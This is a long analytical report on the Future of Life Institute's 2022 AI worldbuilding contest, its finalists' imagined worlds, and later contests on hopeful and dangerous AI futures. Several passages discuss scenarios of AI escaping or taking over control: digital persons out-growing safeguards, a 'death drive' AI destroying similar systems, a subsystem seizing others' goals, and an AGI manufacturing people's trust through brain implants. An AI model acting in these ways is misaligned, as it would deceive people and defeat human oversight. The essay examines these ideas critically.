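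The team's AGIs are "digital persons". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview with Whitaker and Kamande, systems like ChatGPT prove too limited to become truly human-like. Whitaker doubted that a system which recombines its training data could make a leap like Einstein's from the physics of 1905 to general relativity. In the team's world, the breakthrough comes from computers that copy the structure of the brain and remove the usual separation between memory and processor, as technology24foryou describes. Whitaker said he wouldn't bet on this, and that the story just needed some sort of discovery.

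Humans raise each digital person in a nursery, through constant friendly contact. Digital persons kept under strict control end up stunted or even suicidal. Those that grow up free to argue and make mistakes become attached to people and share something like human moral understanding, so they can see what would be wrong with turning everyone into paperclips. They also help humanity make moral progress. Whitaker imagines them responding to a dispute with a third option that both sides prefer to the original two. Inequality doesn't fall much until the digital persons suggest new ways to reduce it.

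A loving upbringing doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and a digital person could do much more damage than a human if it became vastly more intelligent. The team therefore gave digital people two reasons to avoid becoming so intelligent. A digital person that suddenly upgraded itself would risk losing its sense of who it is. A digital person would also become anxious if it processed too much information too quickly, like somebody whose senses have become painfully sharp. Whitaker acknowledged that the team needed something to prevent runaway growth in intelligence and arrived at these limits by analogy with people.

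They are among the most original ideas in the contest, and they may well make a typical digital person cautious, but they don't make a population of digital people safe. A digital person that was afraid to change itself could help design a successor that was cleverer from the start and had no old self to lose. It could also upgrade in small steps, as people do when they spend years at university. A company that wanted more work done would try to breed out the anxiety. If even one of the 1,000 didn't mind growing quickly, it could overtake the rest, so the world needs a law or some other way to prevent that.

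### Implants, parliaments and melting money

Wagner's post about the finalists mentioned *AI for the People*, entry 262, for its four-page comic. J.R. Harris drew the comic, and Chi Rainer Bornfree and Micah White, a married couple with a long history of activism, worked on the world with him. White co-founded Occupy Wall Street. A rotting apple core in the comic stands for how humanity has consumed the Earth since Eve's first bite.

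In this world, brain implants let people talk with animals. Someone who hears a dog bark can blink to turn on a translation. Bornfree told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that this would make humans realise they are not the centre of the intelligent universe, and so treat nature better. People also get a basic income by selling the data they produce on a social network called OurTime, though Bornfree wasn't sure, when asked, how the network would make money. The US and UK choose lawmakers by lot, as courts choose jurors.

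The team also relies on the implants to keep AI safe. The main servers are in orbit, but part of each AI lives in a human body, which gives it a reason to keep the Earth habitable. However, an AI that shares someone's body might want the body to survive without caring what the person wants. It could also retreat to the servers. Bornfree answered that AIs would enjoy having human senses and that humans and AIs could negotiate over the rest.

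*Computing Counsel* takes a more worried approach to safety. Mark L, a machine learning expert, made it with two friends from an art club. The engineers in its timeline first give AIs a "death drive", an urge to destroy themselves that has to be continually restrained. If an AI escapes control, it should then shut itself down. But one system misjudges the boundary between itself and similar systems and destroys them, and people later feel ashamed of having built minds this way. Mark repeatedly told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that nobody should try giving AIs a death drive.

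Later AIs are "parliaments" of competing subsystems that check each other. Several of them advise each person, and they punish any adviser that starts to grab resources. The subsystems run on chips that are hard to copy, so none can duplicate itself and outvote the others. Mark admitted having no good answer to what happens if one subsystem becomes a little smarter than the rest and takes over their goals.

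The advisers ask one another which products have satisfied people like their user, so advertisements stop working and the ad-supported internet ends. Some AI-made art suits its viewer so well that people can't stop watching. A movement of "neo-ascetics" rejects all this, and some members remove their sexual desire with a treatment that resets brain chemistry.

Basic income comes about through corporate greed. Poor customers have no money left to spend, so companies lobby for a universal payment that their rivals will have to help fund. Mark's example is a company that makes up 20% of the economy and expects to receive 40% of the payments when people spend them. If the scheme costs $1 trillion, the company pays in $200 billion and takes $400 billion in sales. Mark counts this as a gain, but the company keeps only the profit on those sales. At a 10% margin, it would keep $40 billion and be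 $160 billion worse off. It would need a margin of more than 50% to come out ahead, which might be possible if machines did nearly all the work. It might also accept a loss if its rivals lost more.

Rebecca Rapple, a finalist from Portland, Oregon, imagined a world in which brain-computer interfaces connect nearly everyone on Earth to a single AGI called TAI. People earn a currency, Contribucks, by doing good for society. It loses value the longer they keep it, so nobody can get rich by hoarding it. If it lost 2% a month, for example, 100 Contribucks would be worth about 78 after a year. People also join ecstatic group sessions in which they share one another's experiences through TAI.

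Humans don't directly control TAI. They trust her because she says she loves every soul and because they believe she is making their lives better. But that belief is weak evidence when it comes from someone connected to TAI, since an AGI with access to people's brains could produce it whether or not it was true. Rapple's central assumption is that a good AI has to help humanity become better, and the world depends on TAI agreeing about what "better" means.

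### Gloomy about companies, relaxed about alignment

Wagner complained under the Future of Life Institute's launch post that the entries were gloomy about companies and the climate, which is true of most of these worlds. Tonga disappears under the sea in *Digital Nations*. Companies exploit people's attention in *Hall of Mirrors* and do good only by accident in *Computing Counsel*. Bornfree's main worry was that corporations would develop AI just to make money. Things often improve, though. The world of *AI for the People* eventually solves climate change, and Wagner's own world does so with cheap clean energy and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

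Wagner's other complaint, that entrants took alignment too lightly, applies to only half of these finalists. *Digital Nations*, *AI for the People* and Rapple's world all assume that an AI that grows up with people, or is closely connected to them, will care about them. *Peace Through Prophecy*, *Hall of Mirrors* and *Computing Counsel* treat the problem as unsolved, as *To Light* does. But Wagner was talking about the entries in general, and the judges may have weeded out the most careless ones.

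The split follows the authors' backgrounds fairly closely. Vassar had run an AI risk organisation, Wagner was a regular on a forum on the subject, and Mark had found the contest on a site about alignment. The authors who were more relaxed about the risk included activists, an aid worker and a science teacher, the sort of people the institute had hoped to meet outside its usual circles. They contributed drowned islands, talking animals and lawmakers chosen by lot, which a contest among AI safety researchers might never have produced. But they weren't all new to the subject, since Whitaker and Bornfree had both found the contest after reading Max Tegmark's books.

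## What the Future of Life Institute did with the results

When Yelizarova presented the contest in February 2022, the Future of Life Institute hoped to put the worlds "in the hands of storytellers" after the judging. In the launch post, it had suggested that it might work with screenwriters and film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds, or get some of the short stories into major publications.

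The institute seems to have done neither. It made a podcast series about the worlds and became a partner in a contest for television scripts, whose writers could use the worlds for inspiration but didn't have to.

### Eight interviews

*Imagine A World* came out between 5 September and 17 October 2023, more than a year after the institute announced the winners. Each of the eight teams that won first, second or third prize has an episode, but the ten fourth-prize teams do not. According to the institute's episode list, most episodes last about an hour, and the whole series lasts just under eight hours. The fifth episode covers *To Light*, the overall winner.

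Guillaume Riesen hosts the series. The episode with Mako Yass opens with a clip from the interview and a disclaimer, then Riesen introduces the world and asks Yass about his background and influences. Between parts of the conversation, Riesen reads short explanations of the world and of ideas such as AGI. Most listeners will need these explanations because they haven't read the entry.

Riesen is friendly but asks some good questions. In the Future of Life Institute's episode with Yass, for example, Riesen asked why an AI that made its own plans would also be impossible to turn off, since it might become rational but still be stuck in the machine it runs on. Yass replied that this would be good, because people could use such an AI to build one that was definitely safe. Riesen was questioning an assumption that makes the danger in *To Light* so urgent.

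The institute states in the notes to every episode that it does not endorse the episode's ideas. In the series description, it warns listeners that they may love some worlds and not want to live in others, and asks what they would prefer. The disclaimer was prudent because the worlds contradict each other. For example, nobody could campaign for both a single AI that helps run every government and a thousand digital people with nations of their own. But the disclaimer limits what the series can achieve. If the first episode convinces a listener that governments should use prediction markets, the listener learns only that the institute thinks the idea is worth discussing.

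Few audience figures are public. On Zencastr, one of the platforms that carry the series, the Future of Life Institute's episode with Yass had 78 plays by April 2026, and the episode on *Core Central* had 33 by November 2025. The institute directed listeners to Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, where most of them presumably went, so the Zencastr counts don't measure the series' total audience.

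### A murder in a utopian town

In May 2022, while the worldbuilding contest was in its final stages, Hollywood, Health & Society opened the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. Hollywood, Health & Society is a University of Southern California programme that gives film and television writers accurate information about health, safety and security. Its partners for the contest were the Future of Life Institute and the Writers Guild of America East, a union. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, was a sponsor. In the institute's newsletter, Jones described Blue Sky as "very much a follow-up initiative" to the worldbuilding contest.

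The call for scripts from Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) asked for the pilot of a television series that takes place between 2045 and 2100, in a future where people would actually want to live. A pilot could be a comedy or a drama and last 30 or 60 minutes. Writers also had to supply a one-sentence summary and a short account of the main characters and the next few episodes. Every script had to include four themes:

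- racial equity
- reducing climate change or adapting to it
- progress towards peace
- beneficial use of AI

Viewers were also supposed to learn how people had reached this future. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) later moved the deadline from 1 August to 5 August, which gave writers just over ten weeks.

AI mattered much less here than in the worldbuilding contest. Writers had to show it doing some good, but it didn't have to be AGI, and the US, the EU and China didn't have to be in balance. A script could be set in 2100 with an AI that only runs the electricity grid. The later dates also made it easier to skip the difficult years. Screenwriters could explain decades of history in two lines of dialogue instead of filling in a timeline year by year, as worldbuilders had to. That probably makes for better television, but it meant the scripts were unlikely to contain much detailed policy.

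Nearly 100 people or teams entered. Experienced television writers and producers first judged the scripts on writing quality and whether they met the brief. Experts on the four themes then scored them.

Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) announced five finalists in October 2022. Each received $7,500, a mentor and expert advice on revising their script. Their backgrounds included journalism, speechwriting, playwriting and work on pilots for Fox and Amazon. The four who did not win were Gabriele Almon with *A Bright World According to Beto*, Marcella Guerriero with *Ancestral Dreaming*, Peter Andrews with *Inflection Points* and Nathan Patton with *The Things We Harvest*. The five scripts included a political thriller, a drama for young adults and a story in the "solar punk" genre, science fiction about societies that live well on clean energy.

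After another round of judging, Oriana Schwindt won the $20,000 grand prize for *Merryville*. Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) described it as a murder mystery set in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania that has been a model of peace, prosperity and sustainability for 50 years. Schwindt's mentor was Neal Baer, a producer whose credits include *ER*. Including the fellowship, she received $27,500, more than Yass received for creating a fictional world. The contest paid out $57,500 in total.

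Schwindt called herself "an inveterate doomer and writer of dystopia" who had wanted to imagine a better world for once. She enjoyed solving society's problems and then introducing a whole new set of them. A murder suits this approach because a single crime can create drama and give a detective plenty to do while the town remains a good place to live. Too much trouble would spoil a hopeful world. But fictional detectives tend to discover that everybody has been hiding something, and if the model town turned out to be rotten, the story would be one more dystopia. The published summary doesn't identify the murderer.

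No studio or network appears to have produced *Merryville* or any of the other four scripts. Most pilot scripts are never produced, and the timing was poor. About three weeks after Schwindt won, American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly over the use of AI. The contest may well have helped the finalists' careers, but hardly anyone reads an unproduced script except judges, mentors and people who read scripts for a living.

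The institute also recommended a $170,000 grant to the university for Hollywood, Health & Society's work, about three times the Blue Sky prize money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023) page, the grant was meant to encourage positive visions of a future with responsible AI, and to educate people about the risks of nuclear weapons and of irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. The page doesn't give a breakdown of the money among these three purposes, so the share that went to hopeful stories is unknown.

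### Did anyone become more hopeful?

The institute's first goal for the worldbuilding contest was to get people to think about the future more positively. The contest drew 352 participants. Among them were seven youth teams, with teachers or parents as mentors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023).

Some of the prizewinners found the experience valuable. Yass told Riesen that worldbuilding was really useful, because depicting ambitious ideas vividly lets people believe they can build something big and new. Some of the Cambridge team had to think hopefully about the future for the first time. But since these people all won prizes, it would be surprising if they had disliked the contest. The other 126 teams won nothing, and the institute doesn't seem to have published anything about how the contest affected them.

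The institute could easily have asked everyone, at registration and again after the deadline, how likely they thought a good future with AI was and whether they expected to do anything to bring it about. The answers might have shown that the contest made some people more pessimistic, since someone who has to explain year by year how the world avoids disaster may conclude that it probably won't. Vassar, for example, thought society would probably fall apart before it reached his version of 2045. This wouldn't necessarily mean the contest had failed, because a person can become less optimistic about the future and more willing to work on improving it, but a survey would have to measure the two separately.

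The institute also wanted to influence attitudes "on a larger scale", according to the launch post. It tried to reach the wider public through a podcast, whose audience size is unknown, and television scripts, which nobody seems to have filmed. It let people vote and comment on the finalists' worlds but doesn't appear to have published an analysis of what they liked. That would have been useful even if the voters were unrepresentative. If most of them had preferred the familiar world of *Crossing Points* to the immortality in *To Light*, for instance, the institute would have learned something about which hopes to appeal to.

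### Looking for a policy

The contest's second goal was to find ideas for policies and projects. In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute praised the "range of imaginative solutions to daunting global problems" in the entries but didn't name any of them. It also didn't attribute any of its policy work that year to the contest.

The institute's most prominent policy work concerned the EU's AI Act. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI systems such as GPT-3, which can do many different tasks, and sent recommendations to the European Commission in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed to exclude these systems, but in May 2022, under the French presidency, the draft gained requirements for their developers. The institute considers its role in this change instrumental. The idea can't have come from the contest, which opened more than four months after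 the institute sent its recommendations.

One item in the annual report is connected to worldbuilding, but through the 2019 summit rather than the 2022 contest. The institute helped the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with its framework for managing AI risks and emphasised, among other points, that AI systems should be loyal. That advice came about three years after the summit. More than four years have now passed since the 2022 contest, and no documented case of a policy proposal originating in one of its entries has come to light.

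Some of the institute's later work resembles the winning worlds. Both *To Light* and *Peace Through Prophecy* depend on international control of AI, and in July 2026 the institute's newsletter announced a new hub on global governance. But people were proposing international control of AI long before 2022, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the contest influenced this work. Still, an employee who read dozens of entries might use an idea from one of them years later without remembering where it came from.

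All 144 teams had to answer nearly the same prompts, including how their world had avoided an arms race. Somebody could have counted how many relied on a treaty, how many on a single dominant AI, and how many on a frightening accident that made governments act. If, say, two-thirds had relied on an accident, that would have suggested that even people trying to be hopeful don't expect governments to act without one. The institute doesn't seem to have published a comparison like this, or a list of the policy ideas it thought most promising.

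The institute gave worldbuilding a permanent place in the organisation, at least on paper. In 2022 it created a Futures programme under Emilia Javorsky to explore possible futures through storytelling, worldbuilding and forecasting, and then to identify the policies and institutions needed to reach the good ones. The contest was supposed to start much the same process. The programme also counts as a new project, though the institute hasn't credited the contest with inspiring it.

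The contest was a small part of the institute's work. The institute spent $4.4 million on its activities in 2022, and the full advertised purse of $100,000 would have been a little over 2% of that, plus staff time. One good policy idea would have justified the expense, but finding none would be acceptable for such a small share of the budget.

### New friends and old ones

The institute also wanted to meet people outside its usual circles, especially artists and writers. Blue Sky is the best evidence that it did. The partnership put the institute in touch with television producers and a writers' union, and drew nearly 100 screenwriting entries. In June 2022, Aguirre and Javorsky joined Hollywood writers at a public event called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", named partly after the institute's short film about killer drones. But these contacts came through Hollywood, Health & Society, and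 there is much less evidence that the institute went on to work with the worldbuilders themselves.

The institute's annual report lists a recommended grant of a million dollars to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where five of the seven people who made *Core Central* worked. The grant probably would have made sense to the institute even if nobody from Cambridge had entered. The institute justified it by describing the centre's general research and didn't mention the contest. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the institute's board, had also co-founded the centre a decade earlier.

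The same report also recommends $1 million for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1987 that supports the beneficial development of powerful technologies. Foresight runs a project called Existential Hope, which brings together people working on positive futures. Again, the stated reasons don't include the contest. But the two institutes later made a free online course on imagining futures with AI, which Foresight's staff introduced in the podcast episode *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. Its guest lecturers include Aguirre, Anousheh Ansari of XPRIZE and Ada Palmer, the historian whose novels influenced *To Light*. The course may be one of the more useful results of the Future of Life Institute's interest in worldbuilding, because it makes the method available to people who would never enter a contest.

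According to the notes to several podcast episodes, anyone who wants to collaborate with the teams can email the institute. There seems to be no public record of a joint project between the institute and a winning team. Private conversations may well have had results that weren't made public, and a writer who became interested in AI safety through the contest might now work for someone else.

### From good futures to warnings

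The institute's last goal was to improve its messaging. Its launch post argued that it needed hopeful worlds to show people the benefits of AI, because telling them that a danger can be reduced gives them no reason to accept any risk. Suppose somebody hears that a technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and that good regulation could cut this to 1%. If that person can't see what the technology is for, the sensible response is still to refuse it.

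The contest's imagined worlds included many benefits that the institute could have described in its later campaigns, from talking with animals to a pill that prevents most diseases. The institute endorsed none of the worlds, which made them hard to use, but it could have taken elements that several of them share, such as longer lives and freedom from unwanted work. No later campaign appears to have used a winning world in this way.

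The Future of Life Institute's best-known public messages since then have been warnings. In March 2023, six months before the podcast series, it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2024 it held another creative contest, about what could go wrong with AI.

For its 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute asked for works that would help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" It defined superintelligence as AI that performs better than even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. In the brief, the institute argued that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control by default. In its 2022 contest, it had told entrants to assume that humanity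 got through at least five years of AGI without a catastrophe. The two contests give very different impressions of what the institute expects, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because people can try to imagine a way of beating odds they think are bad.

The second contest was also much easier to enter, since entrants could submit a single work in almost any medium, as long as people could see it online. The contest page named the nine judges and explained the three criteria. The most important was how well a work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, and the other two were scientific accuracy and how easily the work could reach a lot of people. The contest received more than 180 entries between May and August, compared with 144 in 2022. These counts are a poor measure of whether danger is more popular than hope, because a worldbuild took far more work than a poster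 or a short video.

The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but the judges were so impressed by Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000. In the film, a group of television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would be dangerous. The institute had complained about dystopian fiction two years earlier, but this film suited its purpose better than most dystopias because the writers have to argue about whether the danger makes sense.

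The other prizes went to a set of magazine covers from the future, an educational video by two young science communicators, a story about a president who follows an AI's mysterious plan, a graphic novel about a spaceship crew returning from Mars, and a video interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Dr Waku, who made the interview, wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. This suggests that the prize led to a specific work, and there is little similar evidence for the worldbuilding contest.

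The judges' comments also suggest why the 2022 entries were hard to use as publicity. One judge struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated guide to AI risk, and others thought a 34-minute film should have been much shorter. The detail in a full worldbuild is good for finding holes in a plan, but few people will read that much for pleasure on a phone.

Some hope remained in the new contest. Beatrice Erkers, a judge who directs Foresight's Existential Hope programme, loved that the short story *Beyond Control* was "not all doomy" and had some hope at the end. The story received an honourable mention, with no prize money.

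In the same part of the annual report as the worldbuilding contest, the institute described its 2022 award to eight scientists and communicators who had developed and popularised the theory of nuclear winter. They had shown that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine far from the war. The institute noted that both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev credited this discovery with helping to end the nuclear arms race. By the institute's own account, then, this horrifying warning did more for policy than any hopeful world has done so far. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because leaders could respond to nuclear winter by giving up weapons that hardly anybody wanted to use, while many people want the things that advanced AI might provide.

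The Future of Life Institute's more recent work has continued to emphasise danger. On its page about the worldbuilding competition, the institute now directs readers to a statement by a broad coalition against unsafe superintelligence. It also recommends *Control Inversion*, a study in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to the people who built them. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Aguirre whether anyone could make superintelligent AI safe, he answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not." The institute hasn't linked this emphasis to the contest's results, and reducing risk had always been half of its mission.

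### The contests that were supposed to follow

The 2022 contest was supposed to be the first of several, some with more radical ground rules, and Yelizarova had mentioned a possible contest about a more distant future. The institute itself doesn't appear to have held another worldbuilding contest with different ground rules, but it has run or supported three other creative contests.

The most recent was the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* (2025), which offered more than $100,000 for videos, stories, infographics and other digital media about an essay by Aguirre. Aguirre argues that people should hold off building AGI and superintelligence, and instead develop powerful AI tools that stay under human control. Entries closed on 30 November 2025, and the institute announced the results in its December newsletter.

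| Contest | What entrants made | Subject | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | A timeline, stories, answers and a media piece | A good 2045 with AGI | $100,000+ advertised |
| Blue Sky, 2022–2023 | A television pilot script | A good world between 2045 and 2100 | $57,500 |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | A work in almost any medium | What superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity | $70,000 |
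| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Digital media | The ideas in Aguirre's essay | $100,000+ advertised |

Blue Sky comes closest to the promised second step, because it asked for hopeful futures under different rules. But it also changed the format, the dates and the kind of people who entered. If its worlds were happier than those of 2022, nobody could tell whether the rules or the tastes of television writers were the reason.

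The organisers haven't published much about what they learned. In May 2022, Jones reported that the team "couldn't be happier" with the number and range of entries, but the judges had not yet chosen the finalists. The annual report is also enthusiastic and only slightly longer. A reader commenting on the launch post had asked the institute to write a retrospective that summer, but none seems to exist. It would have been a good place to answer the critics who had called the ground rules impossible, since the institute by then had 144 entries that had tried to follow them.

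A second worldbuilding contest would be more interesting now than it would have been in 2023. The organisers could keep the prompts and the year 2045 but replace the rule about AGI with a rule that nobody has built it and that people have only the kind of AI tools Aguirre recommends. Readers could then compare the two sets of worlds. If people in the second set lived nearly as long and as well as those in the first, the institute would have a hopeful picture it could endorse, though this wouldn't prove Aguirre right, because the writers decide how long their characters live.

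## The AI Futures Challenge and the Protopian Prize of 2026

In 2026 the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme ran the AI Futures Challenge, which offered $10,000 for hopeful worlds set in 2035. Entrants started from a description in which AI is a powerful tool under human direction. At about the same time, two other organisations held the Protopian Prize, which offered another $10,000 for short stories. Both contests were small, with combined prize money equal to what the Future of Life Institute had offered a single first-prize winner in 2022. But they tried different formats. Existential Hope taught people the method before they entered and moved the imagined world much closer to the present, while the Protopian Prize dropped the timeline and prompts and asked for a good story.

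### Ninety minutes of preparation

Existential Hope announced its challenge on 12 May 2026 and said students and beginners were welcome. Entries were due seven weeks later. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team, but had to finish a free online course made by Foresight and the Future of Life Institute. According to the programme's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page, the course takes an hour and a half, and an AI avatar guides students through it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lectures on who gets to decide AI's future, the economist Anton Korinek on what happens to jobs, and Gary Ackerman on red teaming, which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses.

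When the course came out, the Foresight Institute told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that they probably wouldn't learn much from it because they already knew about AI risk. The course was for newcomers, especially those outside technical fields, and worldbuilding was meant to be an easy way into subjects such as governance and alignment. Entrants to the challenge had to take the course, so the challenge also advertised it.

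Students build their world using Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, which has one assignment for each of the five modules. Every world starts from the same description of 2035, in which AI speeds up progress in healthcare, energy, materials and space. But automation has badly disrupted office work, policies such as a basic income haven't kept up, and many people are losing out. This is a harsher starting point than in 2022, when the ground rules required the future to look bright.

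An invented example shows how the assignments work. A student starts with something that gives them hope and turns it into a one-sentence vision, such as "To give every rural patient a diagnosis within a day". The student then chooses a technology, perhaps a cheap blood test that AI can read, and explains who develops it and what unintended consequences follow. Finally, the student chooses three to five values and a way of governing that protects at least two of them. This might be an elected patients' council that can veto any use of the test data, which would protect privacy and fairness.

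The student then uses backcasting, which means working back from the desired future to the present. If most rural clinics have the blood test in 2035, regulators probably approved it by 2033, and large trials were under way by 2030. The student also has to think of an obstacle, another path history could have taken, and something a person could do today to help. The last assignment sums up the world in ten short answers, which cover two technologies, an institution, a transformed sector and a major crisis that people overcame. A picture or video is optional.

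The challenge's entry form also had open-ended questions and a place to upload media. The challenge's prize categories closely match the worksheet's final summary, so entrants probably answered much the same questions.

The best thing about the worksheet is that it twice makes students identify a part of their world that might be too easy or too idealistic. Kokotajlo's main complaint about the 2022 contest was that writers would make convenient assumptions, and these questions at least make people look for them. But students choose which weakness to admit, so the inventor of the blood test could worry about clinics without electricity and never mention that patients can't afford treatment once they have a diagnosis.

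Students must also state whether their world has "Tool AI" or "Replacement AI". These names make "Tool AI" the likely choice, since hardly anybody wants to be replaced. This is one drawback of teaching entrants first, though the course also helps a 16-year-old by passing on some of the ideas that Wagner and Vassar had picked up over years. Some of the strangest ideas in the 2022 contest, such as digital people who would find rapid growth distressing, came from teams that had brought their own assumptions. People who have watched the same lectures and filled in the same worksheet will probably produce worlds that are more alike.

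### Prizes for parts of a world

The programme's own team judged the entries by four criteria. A world had to show something new, and its technology, society and daily life had to fit together. It also had to be ambitious but close enough to the present for a reader to trace a path to it. Finally, it had to be hopeful, which meant "meaningfully good without feeling naive". The requirement for a path from the present is stricter than the 2022 test of plausibility.

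The best overall world won $5,000. Five $1,000 prizes were for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and for the most inspiring vision. The organisers told entrants they could win up to $5,000, so the best overall world presumably couldn't also win a category prize.

These categories fix a weakness of the 2022 contest, which was partly meant to find policy ideas but paid mostly for complete worlds. An entrant who put an excellent idea for an institution in a dull world would probably have won nothing. In the AI Futures Challenge, that entrant could win $1,000, and anyone looking for policy ideas would know which entry to read first.

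Existential Hope planned to name the winners in mid-July 2026, but no announcement has been found. The programme promised to put every submission in its online gallery, which already held worlds by people who had taken the course. Before the judging, the gallery had ten pages of about eight worlds each.

Some of these worlds are modest. In *The Functional Lexicon*, anyone can write software by talking to an AI, which many people can do already. *Equilibrium* imagines healthcare that combines human care with "flawless" artificial intelligence. The question about idealism might have been a reason to reconsider the word "flawless". *Promptopia 2035* has mainly Tool AI, as the course's starting description requires. Another world on the gallery's first page, about villages with little energy that learn faster than anywhere else, is labeled in capital letters as a test of the submission form.

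### What fits into nine years

A history running from 2026 to 2035 would have been too short for the 2022 contest, which could disqualify timelines of fewer than ten years. But a short horizon has advantages. The US will hold only two presidential elections before 2035, so a writer who needs a new American law has to imagine it passing in a country much like today's. Readers will also find out fairly soon whether the events a writer sets in 2030 happened.

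The gallery shows little sign that the closer date made writers more cautious about how much can change, as it should have. In *The Open Horizon Network*, the world has moved "completely away from centralized, profit-driven digital monopolies" by 2035. In *The Dawn of the Living Council*, the big corporate networks have failed and open-source AI has taken their place. Nine years is very little time for some of the world's richest companies to collapse or lose their power. These writers seem to have treated 2035 as a distant future, though a handful of entries can't show how most entrants used the shorter horizon.

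The same programme had earlier held a contest for worlds set in 2045, and its winners relied on changes just as large. According to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* interview with the winning team, people in *Cities of Orare* use AI-powered prediction markets to make better decisions together, much as they do in Wagner's *Peace Through Prophecy*. In *FloraTech*, which came third, a network of AI agents with limited abilities and strict ethical constraints has become the "backbone" of a harmonious global society. Changes like these are easier to believe with more time. Wagner's governments needed 16 years of experiments before they signed a treaty on AI, and a 2026 entrant who wanted the same result by 2035 would have little more than half that time.

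The worksheet makes this difficulty easy to miss, because its first date is 2030. A student in 2026 has to suggest one action for today and can then skip about four years, nearly half of the time available. The 2022 rules would have required at least eight events in those years. Somebody also has to start doing things differently during that time, which is often the hardest step to explain.

The other difficulty is that the course assumes AI will still be a tool under human direction in 2035. If AGI arrives in 2028, even a slow takeoff could be well under way by 2035, on Shah's minimum timetable. AI could remain a tool only if AGI takes longer than some of its developers expect, or if people keep control of it or hold it back. The worksheet has no question about which of these happened, much as the 2022 prompts had none about what slowed AI down.

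Existential Hope's next contest, the Meme Prize, offered $10,000 to a single winner for a meme, short video or other brief piece about a realistic, hopeful future, with a deadline of 1 November 2026. One of the criteria was whether people would share the piece widely. The prize was twice that for the best world, although a meme is much quicker to make. That may be sensible if the aim is to reach the public.

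### Kevin Kelly's protopia

The Protopian Prize came from Metagov, a group that works on how online communities govern themselves, and the Public AI Network. It was open from 1 May to 31 July 2026. Its name comes from "protopia", a word that Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and one of the prize's judges, coined for a future that keeps improving in small steps without becoming perfect. Chen, Fritz and colleagues explain in *NEW INC Y11 Creative Science* that Kelly set out the idea in his 2016 book *The Inevitable* as an alternative to utopia and dystopia, and that he expected the improvement to come largely from the gradual build-up of technology.

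If life improved by 2% a year, on whatever measure, it would be about 20% better after nine years and 58% better after 23. A protopian story about 2035 should therefore describe a world most readers would recognise, with some things working noticeably better.

The science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, another judge, explained the idea with a joke in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* (Schroeder, 2026). The Men in Black, who are tired of dystopias and don't believe in utopia, bundle the reader into a van because they want to know how things could get somewhat better through actions that people already know they can take.

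Protopia also makes it easier to give a hopeful world a plot. Schwindt had to add a murder to *Merryville*, but a protopia already has plenty of conflict because people still argue about the next improvement and some earlier ones haven't worked.

The idea fits AI less well. The Protopian Prize's *The Fiction Contest* page contrasts protopian progress with "revolutionary leaps", but people who expect a fast takeoff are worried about just such a leap. Writers who share that expectation could enter only by setting it aside or inventing a reason why AI improved slowly.

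### Public AI and democratic futures

Writers could enter a story of 500 to 6,000 words in either of two categories, each with a $5,000 prize. The Public AI category was for stories about AI developed and run for the public's benefit. ArtConnect's *Write the story of humanity's future*, a copy of the call for entries, suggests subjects such as ethical training, tools that are fair to artists, and collective rather than corporate ownership. At the contest's launch event, Metagov's *Seminar*, the organisers said they also wanted writers to consider which laws, institutions or incentives would make companies use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

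The Democratic Futures category was for stories about people governing themselves. Writers might imagine better ways to make decisions together, new rights against surveillance, or a society in which the public decides which technologies get built. AI could appear in these stories but didn't have to be the main subject.

Both categories decided part of the future that writers were asked to imagine, which the Future of Life Institute had tried to avoid doing in 2022. For example, a story in which a private company sells excellent AI so cheaply that everyone benefits would have been an odd entry for the Public AI prize. Organisations are entitled to pay for stories about what they believe in, but the winning stories aren't evidence that hopeful writers prefer public ownership.

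The Democratic Futures brief also conflicts somewhat with the name of the prize. According to the brief as reproduced in The Grinder's *Democratic Futures Prize* listing, stories should "go beyond incremental reforms of electoral systems" and rethink how democracy works, but a protopian story is defined by incremental progress. Writers could do both by depicting a radical change that starts small, as Wagner's did in a few Chinese provinces. A short story has room to show one town trying such a change, but probably not the years it takes the rest of the country to copy it.

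Most of the judges the organisers named write fiction. Besides Kelly and Schroeder, they included the novelists Ruthanna Emrys, Annalee Newitz, Deji Bryce Olukotun and Hannu Rajaniemi. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, judged the Public AI category, and Emrys judged Democratic Futures.

Metagov arranged an online event where people would read from the winning stories and the writers would talk with judges. The event's page, *Protopian Prize*, listed 206 sign-ups at one point. Metagov promised to notify the winners before the event, but the page doesn't name them. It also planned to celebrate them at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona from 28 to 30 October 2026.

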